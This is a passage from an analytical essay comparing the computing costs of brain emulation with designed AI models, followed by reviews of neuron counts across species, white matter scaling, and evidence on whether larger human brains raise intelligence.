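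Comparing the computing used for a whole task avoids having to match tokens to thoughts. Suppose a person takes four hours to write a short report. Even the least demanding emulation would use about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. Beam could write 3,000 tokens with 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, over 100,000 times less. If it first read sources and worked through several drafts, processing a million tokens in all, it would still use about 400 times less. The comparison is only fair if the two reports are equally good.

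Designed AI clearly exceeds people at some tasks while using very little computing, so emulating a brain to do those tasks would obviously be wasteful. Byrnes quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that a program can play chess better than any person with far less computing than an insect's brain does. Byrnes checked this and found that a chess network probably needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. In image recognition, *Brain Efficiency* reports that trained people can include the right label among their five guesses up to 95% of the time, while the best system in 2021 managed about 99%.

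The comparison is harder for general intellectual work. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that people's main remaining advantage over AI was in working out how to do tasks they did not already know. Developers have since used a lot of computing to address this weakness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes four weeks of training on 10,500 GPUs in which the model made over 100 million attempts at tasks in programming, mathematics, web research and professional work. Its scores were still improving as Reflection added more of this training. But Beam's weights do not change while it works, so anything it learns during a task is lost unless someone saves it as text or uses it in later training, whereas a person remembers it for the next task.

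### The cost of learning

All the figures above leave out the cost of acquiring the ability in the first place. If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is right, a person's brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so Beam's main training stage, with 23.8 trillion tokens, used

6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is only about three human lifetimes, not counting the later practice on tasks. The largest models use much more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 500 lifetimes. These ratios would be ten times larger at Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain.

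People learn from far less text. Cannell estimates that an older person has taken in perhaps 10 billion words, which assumes five words a second for 64 years without sleep. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens are over 2,000 times as many. Cannell suspects the comparison is unfair to language models, because people also learn what words refer to by seeing and handling things. He estimates that a person receives about 10^15 bits over a lifetime, mostly images, against 10^12 bits in GPT-3's training text. By that measure, people receive more data than Beam does. But people who are born blind also learn to speak fluently, so images can't fully explain how people learn language from so few words.

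Games provide a cleaner test, because the person and the machine learn the same thing. Cannell calculates that a Go professional plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional, trained on roughly ten times as many. Cannell says its successor, AlphaZero, matched human champions after 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each. That is 400 million positions, or 4 million games on his assumption of about 100 positions per game, a hundred times the professional's total. He mistakenly gives the total as 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, which would make AlphaZero as efficient as a person.

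Cannell also notes that such programs examine many imagined positions for every real move. EfficientZero, for example, learned to play Atari games at a human level from only two hours of play, but it also ran a huge amount of internal simulation. A designed system can make up for slow learning with extra computing when it can practise in simulation or has plenty of data. Otherwise, a person's ability to learn from a few examples is still a large advantage.

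An emulation of an adult would need no training but would take much more computing to run. An emulation with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would use as much computing in 90 days as Beam's main training stage. The emulation that needs the least computing could run for nearly 80 years on the same amount.

For a single worker, running a low-computing emulation could take less computing in total than training a model like Beam from scratch. The advantage disappears once many people use the model. If Beam serves a million users at a time, each user's share of the training computation equals what the least demanding emulation uses in about 40 minutes.

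Byrnes similarly compares the computing used for learning with the computing used for working. Raising someone to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as a year of that engineer's work. The writer Holden Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio for future AI at several hundred million. Beam's main training stage used as much computing as Beam would need to write continuously for 45,000 years at 50 tokens per second. One explanation for the difference, which Byrnes attributes to the AI researcher Carl Shulman, is that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because people often stop improving at a skill well before they run out of time.

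### Is the brain already near the physical limits?

The most serious objection to calling brain emulation inefficient is that the brain itself is extremely efficient. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy physically possible for a conventional machine of its size. If he is right, a designed system may have little room to do the same work with less energy.

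Cannell starts from the Landauer minimum for erasing a bit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). A switch using so little energy would give the wrong answer about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate falls to about 1%, and at 1 electronvolt errors become extremely rare. He then treats a wire as a chain of tiny devices, each about a nanometre long, that must each spend this energy to pass a bit along. The result is about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, which he says agrees well with measurements of wires in real chips. For a brain with about 10^18 nanometres of nerve fibre, carrying 10 bits per second, this gives

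10 × 10^18 × 10^-19 = 1 watt

The synapses need a similar amount of power. Cannell treats each arriving spike as an analogue multiplication, which represents numbers by amounts of electric charge. Because of electrical noise at the brain's low voltages, each multiplication needs about 100,000 charged particles for 8-bit precision. At roughly 10^14 multiplications per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell allows the brain about 10 watts for computing, half the usual figure for its total power, so by his estimates evolution has left little room to improve the brain's energy efficiency.

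Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire and send signals about a million times more slowly than computer circuits, but energy use rises with speed. A brain-sized machine at the physical limit would use 10 watts at the brain's speed and 10 megawatts at a million times that speed. He argues that, with a fixed energy budget, a large, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one. He also notes that people recognise objects in 100 milliseconds to a second, which gives neurons time for only a dozen to a hundred steps, and infers that the brain's circuits use close to the fewest steps possible.

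*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each part of the energy calculation. A reliable switch has to use more than the Landauer minimum to represent a bit, but physics allows a machine to recover most of that energy afterwards. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 the essay attributes to Cannell's analogue method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

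In the comments, Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which cannot recover the energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He does not expect machines that can recover it to become practical soon, and he thinks the digital estimate ignores the wiring that a real multiplier needs. His claim is therefore limited to what engineers can build with known methods, and new inventions could overturn it.

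Some physicists also doubt that the brain is close to the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel considers this very unlikely, because even a nerve carrying a simple signal to a leg uses far more energy than the information requires. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert makes a similar point about signals within the brain, though he adds that cells do some things, such as building proteins, very efficiently. Cannell would reply that these comparisons use the ideal limit rather than the practical one. His numbers have had little outside review. One reader who admired the essay was surprised at how little it had been discussed, and offered a prize for checking it in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*.

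The dispute matters less for emulation than it may seem, because a computer model of the brain can be very inefficient even if the brain itself is very efficient. By Cannell's own figures, a GPU that runs a brain-sized network has to move 10^15 bits of connection strengths about 3 centimetres from memory to the processor, which the brain does not have to do. Moving them once takes about 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, 30,000 times the brain's 10 watts. A program that reads only the synapses that receive spikes, about once a second each, would still use 3 kilowatts just to move these data.

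Cannell's optimistic forecast for brain-like AI depends on batching, in which many copies of a network run on one shared set of weights. He thinks about 1,000 GPUs could hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it, at about 1 kilowatt per copy. An emulated person who kept learning could not share weights with other copies, so that one person would need all the memory in those GPUs.

A limit on the energy of each operation also doesn't determine how many operations a task needs. A pocket calculator may use a lot of energy per operation and still multiply two numbers with far less energy than a person. Cannell agrees that the brain is inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and restricts his claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. His main evidence on vision is that artificial networks trained on images tend to develop the same early features as the visual cortex.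 Critics in the comments replied that this evidence covers only a small part of thinking. It suggests that a system designed to see will resemble the visual cortex, but gives little reason to expect that a system designed to write software will resemble the brain.

Energy is also a small part of what a mind would cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, even Cannell's 1 kilowatt per copy costs 10 cents an hour. A designed system that used a hundred times as much energy as a brain could still be far cheaper than a human worker, so companies have little reason to copy the brain for its low power use.

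### How quickly the gap changes

The computing that designed AI needs for a given task can fall as methods improve. OpenAI found that, over seven years, researchers cut the computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy by a factor of 44, or by half about every 15 months. Such gains also reduce the computing needed to run a model. Reflection says its model Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing that many models of its class need to run.

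Better simulators and chips could run an emulation's brain model faster, and new experiments might allow modellers to leave out more detail. But if builders replaced the brain's algorithm with a better one, as AI developers routinely do with theirs, the program would no longer be an emulation. They could train a smaller network to imitate an emulated person's behaviour, but the result would be a simulation and might not keep all of the person's memories.

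The gap should therefore widen over time for any fixed task. It won't necessarily widen between an emulation and the most capable AI at any given time, because developers tend to use the computing they save to build larger models and train them longer. If leading models come to use 10^15 FLOP/s for each user, they will need about as much arithmetic as the least demanding emulation, but will presumably do much more with it.

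No one knows how far better algorithms could reduce the computing needed for a human-level mind. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably run one on a 286, a chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes doubts the first claim because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little for what a person knows. The chip would also struggle to do even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. In 2023, he guessed there was a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC would be enough, once people had understood the algorithms and spent a few years improving them.

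## Comparisons of brains across species

An emulated brain isn't confined by a skull, so engineers could try to improve it by adding neurons. Nobody knows what that would do to a human mind, but evolution has produced mammal brains that differ in size by a factor of about 100,000 (Neves et al., 2014, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*). Researchers long used brain volume to estimate the number of neurons, assuming that large brains are built like small ones. Direct counts have since shown that this assumption is badly wrong.

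### Counting neurons

Most recent comparisons use the isotropic fractionator, a counting method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. A researcher cuts a preserved brain into blocks and grinds each one in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Shaking then spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so a few drops represent the whole block. One dye marks every nucleus, and an antibody marks only those that belong to neurons. The count is

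neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × share of nuclei that belong to neurons

The older method, stereology, leaves the tissue intact. The researcher counts neurons inside small frames placed at random on thin slices, works out their average density and multiplies it by the volume of the region. *All brains are made of this* reports that the two methods give similar results, but for whales they have disagreed by a factor of four.

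### A scaled-up primate brain

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give the relation between the mass M of the cerebral cortex and its number of neurons N:

M ∝ N^1.09 in primates, M ∝ N^1.58 in other mammals

In most mammals, neurons are larger in species that have more of them, but in primates they stay nearly the same size. So a tenfold increase in the number of cortical neurons makes the cortex about 12 times heavier in primates and about 38 times heavier in other mammals. A giraffe's brain weighs over seven times as much as a rhesus monkey's, but both animals have about 1.7 billion neurons in the cortex.

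Brain mass can be a poor guide to neuron count even among fairly close relatives. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, compared eight species of carnivorans, the order that includes dogs, cats and bears. The brown bear had only about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for the mass of its cortex.

*The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) argues that the human brain follows the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) reports that the human brain's most unusual feature is its total number of neurons, and that its mass and the ratios between its main parts are about what one would expect of a primate with that many. The fit is loose in places. For example, the primate equation predicts 24.5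 billion cortical neurons for a 1,460-gram brain, but the human count by the same method is 16.3 billion.

Humans have nearly ten times as many cortical neurons as rhesus monkeys. If the human mind came mostly from adding more of the same parts, then extra neurons kept helping over that whole range, which is some evidence against the claim that they soon stop helping. But other changes may also have contributed. Evolution had millions of years to adjust the wiring as primate brains grew, and human neurons may do more computing in their branches than other animals' neurons do.

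### Elephants and whales

For *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted the neurons in the right half of one African elephant's brain and doubled the result. The total was 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a person's but has about a third as many neurons.

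| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in cortex (billions) | Neurons in cerebellum (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | 69 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 | 250.7 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | 54.2 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 | 37.2 (disputed) | Not counted |

The elephant is a counterexample to the simple rule that more neurons mean more intelligence. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum best tracks cognitive ability. After counting the elephant's neurons, she and her colleagues emphasized the cortex alone and suggested that the extra cerebellar neurons handle touch and movement in the trunk. That is plausible, but because they revised the hypothesis to fit the elephant, the elephant can't also count as an independent test of it.

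Counts of cortical neurons put animals in a more believable order. The elephant's cortex has 5.6 billion neurons, fewer than the chimpanzee's 6 to 7 billion and the 8 to 9 billion estimated for gorillas and orangutans, but well above the 1.7 billion of rhesus monkeys and 2.9 billion of baboons. Elephants share some abilities with great apes, such as cooperating on tasks and recognising themselves in a mirror.

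The pilot whale does not fit this order. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology on ten animals and found an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons, about twice as many as in people. If they are right, a large number of cortical neurons is not enough for human-level intelligence.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the figure is far too high. They ground up half the brain of a minke whale and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the whole brain, where an earlier stereological study of the species had found 12.8 billion. Their result matches the rule for hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives:

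cortical neurons = e^17.052 × (brain mass in grams)^0.6

For the pilot whales' average brain mass, this gives about 3.5 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the published count. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) predicted low counts for whales before anyone had used the fractionator on a whale brain, so the minke result was a successful test of the rule.

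Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high counts on undersampling, because the earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But a small random sample mainly makes an estimate noisy. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per pilot whale, which implies a chance error of about 1/√198, or 7%, and their estimates for all ten animals fell between 29 and 46 billion. Chance error that small can't explain estimates around 37 billion if the true number is 3.5 billion.

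One of the methods must therefore have a systematic error when applied to whales, unless pilot whales are an exception to the rule. Stereologists might have sampled unusually dense parts of the cortex, or the antibody might have missed many cortical neurons in the minke whale, although it marked 54 billion neurons in the same animal's cerebellum. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* also reports high densities in five species of toothed whale. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that its averages give each layer of cortex equal weight, even though the outermost layer is relatively thick and has few neurons.

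Using the fractionator on a pilot whale could settle much of this. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, from January 2026, gives the human count of 16 billion as the highest recorded in any mammal, which is true only if one rejects the pilot whale figure.

Even correct neuron counts would compare different kinds of neuron. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer spines (the small bumps where many synapses form) than a giraffe's. All of the whale's cortical neurons contain a protein thought to produce heat, compared with only about 35% of those in hoofed mammals. A billion whale neurons may therefore contribute less to thought than a billion monkey neurons.

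Species also differ in their senses, bodies, lifespans and social lives, and any of these could explain a difference in behaviour that researchers attribute to neuron count. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes how easily such correlations can disappear. One study linked relative brain size to mating system, but the link disappeared when a later analysis included the animals' foraging adaptations. Comparisons within a species, such as between people with larger and smaller brains, avoid some of these problems.

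No species has had a human-type brain much larger than ours. Elephants and whales have large brains of other types, so we can't learn from them whether a primate cortex with 32 billion neurons would think better than one with 16 billion.

### White matter

Larger brains also have physical costs that an emulation might avoid. Grey matter contains most of the brain's neurons and synapses. White matter consists mainly of long fibres that connect distant regions, many of them wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. In 2000, Zhang and Sejnowski found that, across mammals, white matter volume W grows faster than grey matter volume G:

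W ∝ G^1.23

Doubling the grey matter therefore multiplies the white matter by 2^1.23, or about 2.35. According to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which compared 14 primate species, the share of white matter rises from about a third in small brains to 48% in people. Suppose a human cerebrum (the cortex and the white matter beneath it) has 52 units of grey matter and 48 of white. Doubling the grey matter gives

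2 × 52 = 104 units of grey matter, 2.35 × 48 ≈ 113 units of white matter

The total is 217 units, only 8% more than if everything had doubled. With ten times the grey matter, white matter would fill 61% of the cerebrum. Wiring takes up a steadily larger share of the brain as it grows, but there is no obvious size at which it suddenly makes further growth impractical.

Later measurements suggest that the exponent varies between groups of animals. For monkeys, apes and humans, *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.30. In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) found separate curves for rodents and primates. By their figures, doubling the number of cortical neurons makes the cortex, including its white matter, about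 3.1 times larger in rodents but only about twice as large in primates.

Large primate brains limit their wiring partly by connecting their regions more sparsely. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found that larger brains have fewer connections and longer paths between regions, and more differences between the two hemispheres.

Chip designers use Rent's rule to describe how the number of wires leaving a block of circuitry grows with the number of components inside it. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* uses the same kind of rule to derive the relation between white and grey matter, and predicts that the exponent will differ between types of brain. The exponent therefore seems to depend on how a brain is wired as well as on its size.

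### Delays between distant regions

Signals take longer to cross a larger brain. In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994) calculated that an average insulated fibre needs more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal from one human temporal lobe to the other. A task that required four crossings would need over 100 milliseconds for transmission alone. They proposed that the brain therefore gathers the circuits for fast, detailed work in one hemisphere, which would explain why the hemispheres specialise. They predicted strong specialisation in elephants and whales too.

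If a brain doubles in volume but keeps its shape, distances grow by about 26%, and a 25-millisecond delay becomes about 31 milliseconds. Wider fibres could prevent this because they carry signals faster. Signal speed in an insulated fibre is roughly proportional to the fibre's width, so a fibre that is 26% longer must also be 26% wider to keep the delay the same, which doubles its volume.

Only a few fibres seem to be thicker in larger brains. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* found that most fibres were about as thin in people as in a macaque, but the thickest one found was 9 micrometres wide in a human brain and 6.5 in the macaque. The study cites 2008 measurements by Samuel Wang and colleagues as part of the evidence that larger mammals have a small number of additional thick fibres. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* suggests that wider, better-insulated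 fibres help explain why brain rhythms often have similar frequencies in small and large animals. A large brain can therefore keep some long-distance signals fast while most slow down.

Cipollini and Cottrell (2013), in *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling*, dispute the link between delay and specialisation. Ringo and colleagues had supported the link by training small artificial networks, each divided into two halves, with short or long delays between the halves. They then cut the connections between the halves. When there was little time for the task, the long-delay network lost less accuracy, which suggested that its halves had learned to work separately.

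Cipollini and Cottrell shifted one of the two curves by nine time steps, the difference between the delays, and the curves matched. They took this to mean that the longer delay only postponed the start of cooperation. The halves had also shared a set of output units, so they could influence each other even without the connections meant to link them.

Biological evidence also counts against the idea. Small-brained animals have asymmetric brains, and people with more thin, slow fibres between their hemispheres tend to show less specialisation. Cipollini and Cottrell suggest that the hemispheres specialise because the fibres between them are so thin in childhood that signals arrive at unreliable times. When they added a little noise to the connections between the halves of their own networks, the halves came to depend less on each other.

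The original explanation still has supporters. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided*, a 2022 modelling study, suggests that longer delays in large animals could favour specialised hemispheres and local clusters of related memories. If delay causes the specialisation, engineers could make an emulation less specialised by shortening its delays. But if unreliable signals in childhood cause it, the scanned adult brain would already be specialised, and faster connections would not undo that.

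### Energy and feeding time

A brain's energy use grows roughly in proportion to its number of neurons, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*. Doubling a person's neurons would therefore add about 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day. Most people today could get that much extra food, but an ape living on raw plants would have struggled to.

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how large a body and how many neurons an ape could sustain, given the hours available for feeding and the calories in raw food. In their model, the calories a primate finds per hour grow as body mass to the power 0.526, so an animal twice as heavy finds 1.44 times as many. Under the usual three-quarter-power rule for metabolism, it needs about 1.68 times as many, so it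 has to feed 17% longer even without extra neurons. Great apes could therefore sustain a large body or many neurons, but not both. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think human ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available.

Cornélio and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, object that the 0.526 exponent comes from ten primate species that mostly eat plants. They assumed instead that foraging efficiency does not depend on body mass, because early humans may have eaten more meat and fat. National Geographic adds that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which might by itself explain why their brains are not larger. The disagreement is about what removed the limit in our ancestors, and because software does not need to find food, it makes little difference to how far software can scale.

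### A maximum useful size

In *Evolution of the human brain*, Michel Hofman (2014) combined several of these costs to estimate how far a primate brain could usefully grow. He estimates that its processing capacity peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain, and expects further growth to make the brain less efficient.

The estimate rests on trends across living primates. Grey matter grows almost in proportion to brain volume (to the power 0.985), while white matter grows as volume to the power 1.24. The two trends can't both continue indefinitely, because a nearly constant share of grey matter and a rising share of white matter would eventually add up to more than the whole brain. At some point, white matter would have to displace other tissue, or the brain would have to use less wiring.

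Hofman's limit assumes that these trends hold well beyond the largest living primate brain, our own, and that no better layout evolves. It also applies only to brains of the primate type, since elephant brains exceed 3,500 cubic centimetres and fin whale brains weigh about 7 kilograms. If the human count of 16.3 billion cortical neurons grew with brain size at the usual primate rate, a brain at Hofman's limit would have 35 to 40 billion, so even this fairly pessimistic estimate allows more than twice the human number.

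### Which limits would apply to software

| Limit | Cause in an animal | What happens in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Skull and birth | The head has to fit through the birth canal | Vanishes |
| Blood supply | Every neuron needs oxygen and nutrients | Vanishes, though the machines need cooling |
| Food | Feeding takes hours and yields limited energy | Vanishes, though the machines need electricity |
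| Wiring | Long fibres take up space | Changes form: memory for synapses and bandwidth for spikes |
| Delay | Signals travel slowly along thin fibres | Changes form: latency between chips and machines |
| Coordination | Many specialised regions have to work together | May remain |
| Development | Regions grow and connect in a particular order | May remain |
| Learning | Experience has to set the strengths of synapses | May remain |

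The memory needed to add neurons to an emulation depends on how engineers connect them. Storing 10^14 synapses takes 800 terabytes. If engineers double the neurons and give each one the usual number of synapses, the memory doubles to 1,600 terabytes. If every neuron instead keeps the same chance of connecting to every other, the number of synapses quadruples and the memory rises to 3,200 terabytes. Connections are sparser in large primate brains, which suggests that their evolution was closer to the first option.

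Coordination may remain difficult even without long fibres. *Network efficiency in autism spectrum disorder and its relation to brain overgrowth* notes that larger brains are divided into more modules and have relatively fewer long-distance connections. Software could make every connection equally fast, but the emulation would still need to combine the results from its modules and settle conflicts between them. A scanned human brain would have learned to do this only at its original size.

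Development is harder to imitate because nobody has an enlarged human brain to copy. A child's brain regions adjust to one another as they grow over many years. Engineers who added neurons to an adult emulation would have to choose where each one connects, or simulate enough of the growth process for the connections to form by themselves.

The new neurons would also start without any of the person's knowledge. Herculano-Houzel reported in 2019 that species with more cortical neurons tend to mature later. This fits the idea that a larger cortex needs more time to learn, but doesn't prove it. An emulation could run faster than a living child, but it would still need years' worth of varied experience, which someone would have to supply.

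## Experiments and human studies on larger brains

Human brains vary in size much less than brains do across mammal species, but they share one basic design, so comparing people gives some idea of how size matters when the architecture hardly changes. Animal experiments can go further because researchers can alter a brain's growth and compare the result with untreated animals.

### Brain volume and test scores

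A correlation runs from 0, when two measures have no linear relation, to 1, when one predicts the other exactly. In 1991, the first study to measure living people's brains with MRI found a correlation between brain volume and intelligence of 0.51 in 20 men and 0.33 in 20 women. Larger studies have mostly found weaker correlations. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24.

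They then repeated the analysis in 432 defensible ways, varying which people and tests they included and which statistical methods they used. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Selective reporting seemed to have inflated the average somewhat. Gignac and Bates had earlier argued that the correlation was about 0.40 when measured with very good intelligence tests, but their analysis used only about a fifth of the samples then available.

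*Are bigger brains smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence after controlling for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. Grey matter accounted for more of the correlation than white matter did. The study used brain scans of 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large health study, and the researchers published their analysis plan in advance to avoid selective reporting.

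Their intelligence test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes. The same people's scores on different occasions correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69, and a noisy test makes any correlation look weaker than it is. In their manuscript, Nave and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by 0.60, which gave 0.32. But the standard correction divides by the square root of the test's reliability:

0.19 / √0.60 ≈ 0.25, 0.19 / √0.69 ≈ 0.23

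These figures are very close to Pietschnig's 0.24. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites 0.276 for 18,426 UK Biobank participants. The true value is therefore probably between 0.2 and 0.3.

### Whether size is the cause

Brain size and test scores could be correlated because some families give their children both better nutrition and better schools. *Family Finances Shape Children's Brain Development, Study Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports research in *Science* in which family finances and neighbourhood opportunities accounted for about 16% of the variability in children's brain function. That study was about brain function, not size, but upbringing could plausibly affect both brain growth and test scores. When Nave and colleagues controlled for neighbourhood deprivation and place of birth instead of genetic ancestry, the correlation was still 0.19.

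Comparing siblings is a stricter test, because they usually grow up in the same home. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, an early attempt, had only 36 pairs of siblings. A sample that small would miss a true correlation of 0.18 about four times in five. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) studied 1,022 people with brain scans and found a within-family correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. In another sample of 2,698 people, using head circumference, they found 0.19. So roughly three quarters of the correlation between brain size and intelligence seems to remain when siblings are compared.

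If a larger brain raises intelligence, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also tend to raise test scores. Variants that raise scores need not enlarge the brain, since they could work in other ways, such as by improving how synapses change. Lee and Morris (2025) review results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 linked to intelligence affected brain volume in the same direction. They conclude that the association between brain volume and intelligence is "probably causal".

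They also warn that the pattern weakens as larger studies add more variants. Volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. If so, adding neurons in the right places might help more than the correlation with total volume suggests. If volume is instead a proxy for healthy development in general, adding neurons to an emulation might not help at all.

Intelligence may also affect the size of the cortex. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, studied 11,289 UK Biobank participants and found that the surface area of the cortex explained 2.7% of the variation in intelligence scores. Using genetic analysis, they estimated the effect of area on intelligence at 0.13 and the effect of intelligence on area at 0.31, though the second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.49. Learning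 may change the cortex, so a clever person's larger cortex could partly result from how they have used it. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure*, also from 2025, found that greater brain volume raised cognitive ability, but estimates from different genetic variants differed by more than chance would explain.

### What a larger brain would predict

IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. For a brain z standard deviations larger than average, the expected gain is

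gain in IQ points = 15 × r × z

| Correlation | One standard deviation larger | Two standard deviations larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (lowest estimate) | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| 0.20 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 0.24 | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 0.37 (highest estimate) | 5.6 points | 11.1 points |

Nave and colleagues found that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points. Pietschnig and colleagues convert a correlation of 0.24 into only 0.9 points, but they seem to have multiplied the IQ standard deviation of 15 by the share of variance explained (6%) instead of by the correlation.

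All these gains are averages, and individuals vary widely around them. At a correlation of 0.2, about a third of people whose brains are two standard deviations larger than average would score below 100. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bigger Brains Linked With Slightly Better Cognitive Performance* quotes one of Nave's co-authors as saying that factors other than brain volume account for 98% of the variation in test performance.

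It is tempting to apply the formula to a doubled brain. Chou and colleagues' participants had an average cortical area of 1,689 square centimetres, with a standard deviation of 159. Doubling the area therefore means going up by 1,689 / 159, or 10.6 standard deviations, and with a correlation of 0.2 the formula gives

15 × 0.2 × 10.6 ≈ 32 points

That would raise an average person's score to 132, which about one person in 60 reaches. The same formula gives a gain of 287 points for a cortex ten times as large, but that figure has no meaning because the scale compares people with one another.

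Neither number is a sound prediction, because nobody in the data has a brain anywhere near that size. If area follows a normal distribution, the largest cortex among 11,289 people should be about four standard deviations, or less than 40%, above average. Nave and colleagues report that the relationship seems weaker, or even absent, at the extremes of their own sample. That might indicate diminishing returns, but the largest and smallest brains are also the most likely to reflect a medical condition.

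The slope doesn't reliably predict differences even between groups of ordinary people. Men in Chou's sample had about 11% more cortical area than women, partly because they were bigger. If the relationship within each sex also held between the sexes, men would have answered 0.37 more of the 13 questions correctly than women. The actual difference was 0.23. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports very small or no sex differences in average intelligence overall, and suggests that other features of the brain make up for the difference in size. Researchers also disagree about whether the slope is the same for both sexes. Nave and colleagues found nearly equal correlations, while *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* found significant correlations for women in every group it studied, but not for men in two of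 those groups.

A person with a naturally large brain has had it since childhood. All its neurons formed together, connected during the same period of growth, and learned from the same experience. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if engineers added neurons to an adult brain. Its slope could overestimate or underestimate the effect.

### Adding neurons to animals

*ARHGAP11B* is a gene found in modern humans, Neanderthals and Denisovans, but not in chimpanzees. It began as a partial copy of an older gene after the human and chimpanzee lines separated about five million years ago. According to *The Gliocentric Brain*, it gained its effect on brain growth when a single letter of its DNA changed.

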